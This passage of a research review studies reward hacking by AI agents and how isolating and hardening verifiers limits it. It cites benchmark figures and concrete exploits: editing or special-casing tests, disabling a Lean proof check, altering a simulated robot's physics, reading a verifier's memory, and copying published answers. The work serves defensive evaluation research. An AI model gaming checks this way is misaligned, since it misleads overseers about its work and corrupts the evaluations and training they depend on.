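*Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 more capable models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman gave them multi-step jobs such as building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs or speeding up a program. The system prompt described the tools and said where to find the task, without mentioning evaluation or monitoring. In the baseline, grading scripts and files related to the answers sat near the agent's own files, as they do in several public benchmarks. Thaman then added four protections, one at a time and all together:

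| Condition | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, protected files and strict checks on output format | 3.8% |
| Unneeded files removed from the agent's view | 4.1% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The individual reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the maximum possible reduction of 6.5 points, so the protections must partly block the same exploits. Only the first two concern what the agent can reach, and Thaman didn't test them as a pair. If adding a protection never increases the exploit rate, using both would leave exploits in 0.8% to 3.8% of runs.

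Task success barely changed, from 83.2% in the baseline to 82.8% with all four protections. If every blocked exploit had turned a success into a failure, success would have dropped by up to 5.7 points, so this is some evidence that agents did the work honestly once the shortcuts were gone. Thaman also describes a log-analysis task on which OpenAI's o3 found an index belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. When the folder with the index was removed, o3 solved the task properly.

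Only about 19% of the exploits were tampering. Another 24% used leaked information, and 31% involved skipping required steps or inventing results. The average also combines models with very different exploit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, so hardening could not lower their rates there, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them in 13.9% of runs and o3 in 11.8%.

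As with the locked evaluator, part of the improvement comes from giving the agent fewer opportunities to cheat. The benchmark counts reading the grader's metadata as an exploit, and removing the metadata folder makes that exploit impossible. That is a good reason to remove the folder, but the lower count is little evidence of whether the agent has become less inclined to cheat.

### Reading the tests and editing them

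*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to a clean comparison of read and write access for agents not told to cheat. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that at least one contradicts the written specification, which means an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and report any test that conflicts with the specification. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of one set of multi-file tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on about half.

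Making the tests read-only stopped edits to them from counting, but left other ways of cheating open. It worked best for models that cheated mainly by editing the tests, as Opus 4.1 did. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that recognise a particular test and return the expected answer. This requires knowledge of what the test contains, but not write access to it.

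Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. An agent that can't see a wrong expected answer has little chance of producing it, so a low rate was likely from the start. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, where agents use them to find their own mistakes. Read-only access restored that performance, so removing only write access does little harm to honest agents.

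Newer models often open the reference solution or grading tests when they have read access to them. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put both in a folder in the agent's file system for 89 command-line tasks, and a monitor recorded every access. When the prompt contained no warning, Kimi K3 opened these files on 22.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 30.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 34.5%, GLM-5.2 on 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%.

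Some of these cases may not count as cheating. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. An instruction not to access solution or test files reduced the rates to between 0% and 7%. A more general warning about vulnerabilities lowered the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it, Gemini still opened the files on 16.3% of tasks. Moving the files out of reach protects them even from a model that handles such instructions badly.

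### An audit of verifiers under attack

Experiments with agents told to cheat need tasks where cheating is possible, and existing benchmarks contain many. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues report an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were told to pass the verifier without doing the work and couldn't see its code. They managed this on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model judged which successes were cheating, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms.

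Other papers on the same 3,632 successful attacks give different totals. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331 vulnerable tasks, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323 out of 1,968, or 16%. The totals of 323 and 409 include the same 238 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, but differ on the Terminal Bench family, whose collections overlap. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, one paper reports 13 vulnerable tasks out of 89 and the other reports 47. Neither paper explains the difference, so the audit supports "roughly a fifth" better than it supports any exact figure.

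Bercovich and colleagues point out that the exploits are specific to each task rather than to the software that runs the evaluation, which makes them harder to patch. Moving the verifier is one general change that leaves the checks for each task as they were.

### Separating and then hardening the verifier

Zeng and colleagues compared three versions of the same tasks. In the original version, the agent works in the environment where the verifier will later run. A program produces the separated version by running a reference solution in a throwaway container and listing the files that the solution changes. After the agent finishes, only the listed files go to a fresh sandbox that contains the verifier. The first list is broad and usually includes the whole working folder.

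The hardened version starts from the separated one and goes through up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. A model reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to cheat, and a second agent patches any weakness the first one finds. A patch takes effect only if it passes a review, known honest solutions are still accepted, and a fresh agent can solve the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, did this work on the Terminal Bench tasks at an estimated cost of $1.45 per task.

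Three stronger models then attacked each version, with three attempts per task. In one condition they saw only the task and its environment. In another they also saw the verifier's code and the list of files it would receive. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, in percent, for the original, separated and hardened versions:

| Tasks | Attacker | Verifier's code hidden | Verifier's code visible |
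|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
| Terminal Bench (102) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |
| KernelBench (53) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
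| KernelBench (53) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |
| SETA (155) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
| SETA (155) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |

Separation lowered the cheating rate in all nine rows when the code was hidden, by an average of 39 percentage points. When the code was visible, separation lowered the rate in five rows and raised it in four, and the average change was close to zero. Hardening then lowered the rates with visible code considerably, but the lowest was still 40%.

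Separation barely changed how often agents solved tasks honestly. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 did so in 93.1% of attempts at the original tasks, 94.4% after separation and 91.2% after hardening. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the comparison excludes tasks that a solver couldn't complete after separation. Only 155 of 241 candidate SETA tasks passed all the initial checks.

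The attack rates also don't describe benchmarks in general, because the 102 Terminal Bench tasks were selected as ones that Luna could both solve and cheat on. The rate across all tasks could be much lower than the 69.9% found on these, and that figure doesn't measure how often Opus 5 would cheat without being told to.

### Moving the stopwatch

In KernelBench, an agent has to write a program that runs faster on a graphics processor than a reference version. The verifier has to run the submitted program to time it, so putting the verifier in a separate container doesn't keep the agent's code away from the measurement. Zeng and colleagues therefore also moved the timing into a separate process that monitors the graphics processor from outside.

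This is the clearest success for separation in the data. For GPT-5.6 Sol with the code hidden, the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to zero. An attack counted as successful if the reported speed-up was at least tenfold and the judging model classed the program as a cheat. Zeng and colleagues changed the container and the timing together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Timing is also a favourable case, because the measurement can come from hardware events that the agent's program doesn't normally control. Most Terminal Bench tasks have no equally simple external signal, and the drop there was smaller.

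When the code was visible, however, separation made little difference even on KernelBench. Sol succeeded in 96.9% of attempts, about the same as before. Each attacker could still find a program that satisfied the checks without doing the intended work.

### What happens without separation

To measure the contribution of separation to the final result, Zeng and colleagues also ran all the rounds of attack and repair on verifiers that they hadn't separated. A further condition gave the attackers eight published exploit patterns in place of the verifier's code. All eight interfere with the programs or files that a verifier relies on when it runs in the agent's environment. These are the success rates for Opus 5 on Terminal Bench:

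| Version | Code hidden | Code hidden, exploit patterns supplied | Code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Hardened but not separated | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separated but not hardened | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and hardened | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

With the code hidden, a single automatic separation worked slightly better than up to 15 rounds of repair without separation. It did far better against the known exploit patterns, which makes sense because they depend on sharing an environment with the verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues had earlier tried to repair 77 Terminal Bench verifiers without separating them first. When Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same eight patterns after those repairs, they still worked in 39% of attempts, down from 50%.

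The last column shows that separation helps against an attacker who can read the code, mainly when combined with hardening. Separation alone lowered the rate by 3.2 points and hardening alone by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 36.2. A plausible explanation is that an informed attacker can interfere with the programs that carry out a new check unless the verifier is separated, while a separated verifier that hasn't been hardened still has weak checks for the attacker to find.

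### Is the remaining protection mostly secrecy?

Opus 5 beat the separated Terminal Bench verifiers in 30.1% of attempts when their code was hidden and in 96.1% when it was visible. On KernelBench, the figures were 3.1% and 92.5%. Separation is supposed to protect the reward by removing write access, but if that were enough, hiding the code should make little difference. The gap suggests that much of the protection after separation comes from the attacker not knowing what the verifier checks. There are other possible explanations, some of which the data can test.

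One possibility is a ceiling effect. Opus 5 started at 99.3% with the code visible, so a real improvement might barely change the percentage. Odds, the number of successes per failure, avoid this problem. For Opus 5 on Terminal Bench, separation cut the odds from 2.3 to 0.43 with the code hidden and from about 142 to 25 with it visible, a five- to sixfold reduction in both cases. From this row alone, one could conclude that separation works equally well in both conditions and that informed attackers start much further ahead.

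Other rows rule this out as a general explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on KernelBench was only 64.2% with the code visible, so it had plenty of room to fall. After separation it rose to 74.2%, while the hidden rate dropped from 50.9% to 1.3%. With only about 159 attempts per condition, the rise may be chance, but a drop as large as the hidden rate's would be hard to miss.

The code may have helped only because it gave attackers a longer prompt and more encouragement to keep looking. The exploit patterns partly control for this, since they also added material and urged the attacker to adapt it. After separation, Opus 5 did worse with the patterns (18.3%) than with no help (30.1%), so extra material doesn't help by itself. The control is only partial because the patterns may have directed attackers towards exploits that separation had already blocked.

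More seriously, separation doesn't remove all write access. Some of the agent's files have to reach the verifier, and the initial list of permitted files was broad. An attacker who sees the list and the verifier's code can work out which of these files will influence the result. Zeng and colleagues tested how much the list mattered by freezing it and letting the repair agent change everything else. With the code visible, Opus 5 then succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, compared with 63.1% when the repair agent could also shorten the list. Leftover write access therefore explains some of the apparent dependence on secrecy, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5 still succeeded about five times as often with the code visible as with it hidden after the full repair.

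The remaining attacks also include gaming, which separation can't stop. For example, *BenchShield* (2026) describes two runs that earned full reward from an isolated verifier on Terminal-Bench 3. This qualifies the reading somewhat without contradicting it, because secrecy protects a flawed check by making the flaw hard to find, and it would matter less if the check had no flaws. Zeng and colleagues don't report what share of the successful attacks was gaming, so we can't tell how much improving the checks alone could help.

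On one KernelBench task, Zhong, Segal and colleagues found that attackers who could read the verifier's code twice found a way to inflate the speed-up by slowing down the reference program. None of the 49 attackers without access found it, although in principle they could have guessed the formula for the speed-up. Zeng and colleagues found that verifiers ended up weaker when the attacker used to harden them could not see the code. Opus 5 then succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts to exploit the finished verifiers when it could see their code and 25.8% when it could not. When the hardening attacker could see the code, those rates were 63.1% and 12.1%. It may be worth hiding the code from the agent, but the people and models who test the verifier need to read it.

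All of this evidence comes from agents told to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* provides the closest evidence on ordinary agents, and its results are similar: some cheating remained when tests were read-only, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated it. No experiment has yet given ordinary agents a separated verifier and varied whether they can read its code. Most would presumably search less hard for ways to cheat than agents told to do so, so hiding the code could make less difference for them.

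### How long secrecy lasts

If the protection does depend partly on secrecy, an agent may be able to weaken it by learning what the verifier checks, even without seeing the verifier's file. With the code hidden, Opus 5 still beat 47.1% of the separated Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts, though only 30.1% of its individual attempts succeeded. An agent in training gets many more than three attempts, and the reward after each one gives it some information about the checks.

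An agent may also already know the tests, because many are public. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the verifier rebuilds the submitted program from the agent's source code and runs it as a user that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs. It also ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. These measures don't stop an agent from using what it already knows about public tests, so for tasks that upgrade a program to a new version, the designers add modified tests whose expected outputs the agent has never seen.

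## What still gets through when the verifier is out of reach

A separated verifier still has to receive something the agent made. Otherwise the score would carry no information about the work. The handoff is therefore a causal path that no designer can remove:

□ action → ○ submission → ○ verifier's result → ◇ reward

In the warehouse, a cage keeps the robot from touching the counter, but parcels still have to pass in front of it. A parcel with a flashing lamp inside might register as forty arrivals.

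When a verifier checks a software agent's work, the result depends on the submission and on the environment in which the verifier runs. Without separation, the agent can change both. Separation puts the environment out of the agent's direct reach, but the agent can still look for a submission that the verifier accepts even though the task isn't done. And if the task is to write a program, the verifier usually has to run it, so the program may be able to change the environment from inside.

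### Seven conditions for a trustworthy reward

*BenchShield* follows a reward through six stages:

setup → agent's work → handoff → scoring → collection of the reward → release of the results

It sets out seven conditions that these stages should meet:

1. The agent can't see protected material, such as hidden tests or answers.
2. The agent can't change or control anything that belongs to the scoring.
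3. Only the outputs that the task asks for reach the verifier.
4. The reported score comes from the verifier and not from something the agent wrote.
5. A crash, a timeout, a skipped test or garbled output counts as a failure.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files don't reveal protected material or contaminate the next run.
7. Work that passes the check does what the task intended.

A program can check the first six from records of the run. The seventh depends on what the task means, so *BenchShield* leaves it to a separate review.

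The paper applies these conditions to 456 runs, selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run, and the final labels show reward hacking in 314 runs (69%). These runs contain 419 episodes, where an episode is one causal route that the agent tried, including any retries, whether or not it succeeded. The 69% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the runs aren't a random sample and people had asked for some of the exploits.

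The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents typically did some legitimate work first, which fits the idea that cheating becomes attractive when honest work stalls. Many episodes also broke several conditions in sequence. In 21 of them, the agent gained control of part of the scoring (condition 2) and then benefited from an error that counted as a pass (condition 5). Separating the verifier from the agent can remove the usual first step, but the agent could still trigger the faulty error handling another way.

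### Six isolation measures, each used alone

*BenchShield* takes 178 task packages (each the instructions, files and checks for one task) with at least one hacked run and works out which episodes each isolation measure would have made impossible. A package counts as fixed on a condition only if the measure would have stopped every episode that broke that condition.

| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed task packages fixed |
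|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% on conditions 1 to 4 |
| Verifier's files hidden until scoring | Most of the above effect on condition 1 |
| Read-only task files | About a third on condition 2 |
| Agent runs as an unprivileged user | About half on conditions 1 and 2 |
| Limits on system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Network blocked | 2% |

A separate environment was also the only measure that helped with condition 6. None of the measures fixed conditions 5 or 7 in any package. Moving a verifier to a different container doesn't change whether it treats a crash as a pass or whether its check captures the task.

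Nobody reran the agents with these measures in place, so the comparison doesn't show what a blocked agent would have tried next. Some evidence suggests that agents try other hacks when one is blocked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision of a benchmark built from real changes to public software projects. When the researchers closed the network, some agents that could no longer download a fix forged software libraries instead. Reward hacking might therefore fall by less than the table suggests.

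*BenchShield* also includes a formal model of the six stages, in which a separate verifier blocks all violations of conditions 1, 3 and 4. The actual runs show some exceptions, partly because the model treats a submission as indivisible, while a real one can have something harmful hidden inside it. An agent may also find protected answers on the public web or in a mailbox that the task allows it to search. As with causal diagrams, the proof covers only the routes included in the model.

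One agent placed an answer in a directory it had no permission to write to. It did this through the service that managed its sandbox, which accepted requests from inside the sandbox. The verifier rejected the answer, so the agent earned no reward. The task's designer couldn't have found the weakness by reading the task's files, because it didn't appear in any of them.

### Submissions that interfere with the check

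Some of the exploits that still work involve tampering with the sensor. One task on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line jobs, asks for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The verifier was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the submitted files could change the proof checker's settings. The agent used this to turn off a check that the result depended on, and an invalid proof earned full reward.

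In another run, the agent had to write a program that plans how a two-legged robot walks, jumps and runs. The verifier would run the program and test the planned movements on a simulated robot. The agent wrote a program that altered the simulated robot's physical properties so that almost any movement would pass. A tamper-proof record of the agent's actions would show only ordinary edits to the requested file, because the simulated robot changes only when the verifier runs the program.

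In both cases the scoring program stays the same, but its result no longer depends on the task in the intended way. Moving the whole verifier to another building would not prevent this, because the submission has to go there too. Placing the boundary elsewhere might help. For the proof, the verifier could accept only the text and supply its own settings. For the robot program, it could run the program in one sandbox and pass only the planned movements to a second sandbox that contains the simulated robot.

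Dan and colleagues similarly limit what passes from the agent to the verifier. They extract the agent's edits as a patch, apply it to a clean copy of the project and test that copy. This excludes programs and libraries that the agent altered outside the patch, but anything harmful in the patch itself still gets through.

When a verifier runs a submission, it can also give the submission read access that the agent never had. *BenchShield* describes an agent that had to write a program for grading mathematical answers. The submitted program looked up the expected verdict in the verifier's memory while the verifier was running it. Running the submission in its own process, with access only to the questions, would prevent that lookup.

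### Checks that accept the wrong work

An agent can also still game the verifier, wherever the verifier is placed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* gives several examples from its audit. One task asks for a script that diagnoses failing disks from their diagnostic data. The submitted script ignored the data and used the file names, which included words like "healthy" and "failing". Dan and colleagues also found a task to add a cache (temporary storage that speeds up a program) where the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

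Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, show that a better check can stop a model from listing labels instead of finding the general rule. Each task describes a set of trains and labels which ones go east. An ordinary verifier accepts a rule such as "trains with a red car go east", but it also accepts a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

The improved verifier renames every train and car but leaves colours and other properties unchanged, then applies the model's answer to the renamed trains. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more.

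Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward. The gap between the model's scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing with the ordinary verifier, but stayed near zero with the improved one. The experiment covers a single type of puzzle, and the solution depends on knowing exactly how a general rule differs from a list. An equivalent test for whether a program is well designed is much harder to write.

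A weak check can also look sound until the tasks get harder or the model's reasoning effort is raised. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, the ten easiest levels produced 40 of these shortcuts and the ten hardest produced 458. When they raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its shortcuts went from 0 to 32 to 84.

An agent can also game a verifier that runs exactly as written if the verifier counts errors as passes. *Multi-step SWE* uses a fairly simple remedy, giving a reward of zero if the program doesn't build, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long. But an honest agent can then lose its reward because of a fault in the testing setup. On some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the test software started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed before running any tests. Dan and colleagues had to limit the number of processes on 239 tasks.

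### Answers the agent can look up

On another Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents had to work out which of a telecom company's billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. Another worked from the records and earned the same reward. An isolated verifier that receives only the finished file can't detect how the agent produced it.

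Copying a published answer is technically gaming. Placement can help if it stops the agent from reading the answer, but the verifier's own position makes no difference.

Such copying is common on some benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%.

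The benchmark had 731 tasks, so the model retrieved the fix on about 400 of them, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks. It could apparently solve most of these tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a model that solved 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. These models often copied answers to problems they could have solved themselves, so making honest work feasible is not enough to stop copying.

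These results seem to conflict with the 2% that *BenchShield* gives for blocking the network, probably because the tasks differ. SWE-Bench Pro uses changes that are already public, so the answers are often online, while most exploits in the *BenchShield* runs used something on the local machine. Even related benchmarks can differ. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench say that finding solutions on the internet is the most common form of reward hacking on version 2.0. The US standards agency NIST mentions another test in which blocking one website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks whose answers are public.

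Blocking the network makes copying less successful but may not make agents try it less. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three models on 300 programming tasks, after removing future changes from the project history. They also tested an instruction to work only from the supplied project and not to use published or memorised solutions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model attempted a shortcut, followed by the percentage in which it succeeded:

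| Model | Network open | Network blocked | Network open, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7 / 43.8 | 58.7 / 25.2 | 14.2 / 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7 / 71.2 | 83.3 / 23.9 | 9.8 / 4.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1 / 79.2 | 91.0 / 34.0 | 13.8 / 8.9 |

With the network blocked and the history cleaned, many of the remaining successes probably came from memory. A model may have seen the fix during its original training, and Ludwig and colleagues point out that no change to the environment can stop it from remembering. New or private tasks avoid the problem until their solutions become public.

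The instruction reduced attempts far more than the barrier did. With the network open and the instruction given, the models solved 73% to 77% of tasks, compared with 71% to 77% with the network blocked and no instruction. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and Ludwig and colleagues regard it as an addition to a sandbox. The figures come from language models that judged the transcripts. These judges agreed with people in 88% of cases about attempts and 82% about successes, and could miss a model that recalled a solution without mentioning it.

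In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed even more of the opportunities. The models could read the project but not edit it, the network was closed, and the history contained no later changes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks, though the restrictions prevented them from finding it. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. It met the criteria for cheating on only one of the 20 tasks, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary engineering.

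Some tasks also require the access that makes copying possible. Jain notes that an evaluation may be meant to test how well an agent uses a real project's history and surroundings, in which case sealing them off would change the task.

### How far better checks and narrower handoffs can go

Ordinary engineering can solve this problem in some cases. Designers can let fewer files through, check them more carefully and repair each weakness they find. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a task to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomy. After the verifier was separated from the agent, it still received the agent's whole working folder, so fake tests in the folder could replace the real ones. The first repair let only one source file through. Attackers then interfered with other software that the tests relied on, and later made up answers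 for particular test cases. Each successful attack led to another repair. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against a version with only one round of repair, but failed in all three against the final version, even though it could read the verifier's code.

The average results are less encouraging. Two rounds of repair lowered Opus 5's success rate against separated Terminal Bench verifiers with visible code from 96.1% to 76.8%, but the last five of the fifteen rounds lowered it only from 67.0% to 63.1%. More rounds might help, but at that pace many weaknesses would remain for a long time.

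Repairs are more effective when many tasks share a verifier. Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of published exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, where every task uses the same checking program and one repair can protect them all. Their repairs had much less effect on Terminal Bench, where each task has its own checks. Stronger models attacked the repaired KernelBench verifier without hints or access to its code, and their success rates also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. But attackers who could read the code of hardened KernelBench verifiers still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts in the later tests in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

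Stricter checks can also reject honest work. Without the safeguards that normally vet each Terminal Bench repair, Opus 5's attack success rate fell further, from 63.1% to 57.5%, but its success rate at honest work fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. In the cost-benefit model, a lower success rate at honest work makes that work less valuable and any remaining exploit more attractive. Narrowing the handoff can also cause honest work to fail. On one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed. The mistake was discovered only because a fresh agent attempted the task.

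When the finished work doesn't show how the agent produced it, a reviewer has to examine the run. *BenchShield* gives several language models separate parts of the evidence, such as the submission, its edit history and the agent's use of the network. In a test on 144 runs, the system reached a verdict on 126, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a deliberate exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs. A full review costs roughly $5 to $10 per run, which may be acceptable for a benchmark but would be expensive for training with many thousands of runs.

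## Does training with an unreachable reward teach an agent not to tamper?

Putting a sensor out of reach can reduce tampering in two ways. While the barrier holds, the agent can't tamper even if it tries. The barrier may also change what the agent learns, and so how it behaves if it later gets an opportunity to tamper. Suppose the parcel robot trains for a year with a locked cage around its counter, and then a technician leaves the cage open. Since the lock prevented tampering during that year, we can't infer from the robot's clean record what it will do now.

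Putting the reward signal out of an agent's reach can have a large immediate effect. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small reinforcement learning agent in a grid world received an intrinsic reward, an extra signal meant to guide its learning. All 20 training runs solved the task when the agent couldn't interfere with this signal. When it had an action that reset the signal, only 4 of 20 did, although the agents collected almost the maximum intrinsic reward. Late in training, they used the reset action more than 45 times in a typical completed episode. The paper treats that count as weak evidence of deliberate tampering. Some of the resets were probably chance, because the agents' actions were still about as varied as a random choice among four or five options.

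The effect on later behaviour is harder to predict, and there are good arguments for several different outcomes.

### What training does to an attempt

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a score for each behaviour and chooses high-scoring behaviours more often. On average, one round of training changes the score of behaviour a in proportion to

π(a) × (R(a) − R̄)

where π(a) is how often the agent chooses a, R(a) is the average reward for a, and R̄ is the average reward over everything the agent does.

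Suppose honest work earns 0.5 on average, while tampering always fails and earns 0. If the agent tries to tamper 10% of the time, the score for tampering changes by −0.045 per round. If it tries 0.1% of the time, the change is about −0.0005, ninety times smaller. Training therefore discourages futile tampering quickly when it is common but hardly at all once it is rare. A small tendency to tamper can survive, and it can grow again if the barrier disappears.

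If the agent cannot even attempt to tamper, π(a) and the change are both zero, so the agent learns nothing directly about tampering. It may still learn something indirectly, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, and long practice at honest solutions could make them habitual.

Some failed tampering attempts don't reduce the agent's reward. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score from a protected copy of the evaluation code, an agent could still edit the local copy. In training, an agent that solved the task and also made this useless edit would earn full reward, so the edit would become less common only if it took effort away from the task or lost the agent its reward. Withholding reward for the edit requires detecting it, and the REALab agents that were penalized for detected tampering learned to evade the detector.

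A barrier that stops 90% of tampering attempts can be worse than that rate suggests. If every attempt has the same one-in-ten chance of success, tampering earns 0.1 on average and training discourages it. But if the barrier reliably stops nine methods and misses a tenth method, training lowers the scores of the nine and raises the score of the one that works. Records would show fewer blocked attempts over time, which could look like success, while the agent settled on the unblocked method.

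### Does the agent want its reward?

An agent that has never tampered might still want the reward, and could then tamper at the first real opportunity. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason to expect otherwise. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out that the button causes these changes. On Turner's account, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about pressing it. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it may even have a reason not to press the button, because it can predict that doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead.

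The argument implies that early training is especially important. Because training would reinforce even an accidental press, Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. The barrier would then need to last only until the agent had formed other aims. This is the most optimistic prediction about placement. Cohen, by contrast, thinks an advanced agent would test whether controlling its sensor yields more reward.

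In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objected that training would tend to favour reward-seeking over time, because a system that understands the world well will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by just trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent doesn't explore everything. If reward and task completion go together in its first examples, it may come to want task completion, and a capable agent could then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

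Lukas Finnveden thought training with an unreachable reward could plausibly teach an agent not to tamper if the only way to get reward without doing the task was to seize control of the reward. But if the reward always differs slightly from the task, the agent can nearly always get a little more reward by working out what the person rating it will like.

Finnveden's point applies to separated verifiers too, because many of them still accept some wrong work. An agent trained on them gets regular practice at working out what the verifier checks. Although it never touches the verifier during training, it may still end up tampering with one if it later gets the chance. An unreachable reward is more likely to produce an agent that leaves sensors alone if the reward is also hard to game.

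Turner mainly discusses agents that learn from scratch, and acknowledges that pretraining changes a language model's starting point. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is trained on text about tests, graders and cheating. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make reward hacking more or less common. A model can therefore learn something about tampering without having the opportunity to tamper.

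### The same models with and without write access

*From Rebound to Remedy* comes close to testing this question. The researchers trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems, both with and without the ability to rewrite the function that tested their programs. The prompts never told the models to rewrite it. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

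After training, the researchers gave both versions write access on a separate set of problems and measured how often they rewrote the tests. They then removed the access to measure how many problems the models could really solve. The table gives the percentages for Phi-4-mini, followed by those for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training | Rewrote the tests when possible | Solved problems honestly |
|---|---|---|
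| With write access | 99.9 / 78.9 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| With write access, penalty from a judging model | 31.6 / 23.6 | 8.1 / 4.3 |
| With write access, best penalty based on internal representations | 24.9 / 15.1 | 12.0 / 5.1 |
| Without write access | 2.5 / 1.9 | 15.2 / 6.8 |

Training without access reduced tampering far more than either penalty did, and the effect lasted after the researchers made tampering possible. This is good evidence that sensor placement during training affects later behaviour, at least when the later opportunity to tamper is the same as the one removed.

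It is less clear what the models trained without access learned, because the paper gives no figure for untrained models on this test. If untrained models would also have rewritten the tests about 2% of the time, training without access merely avoided teaching the models to tamper. If the untrained rate was much higher, that training also made them less likely to tamper.

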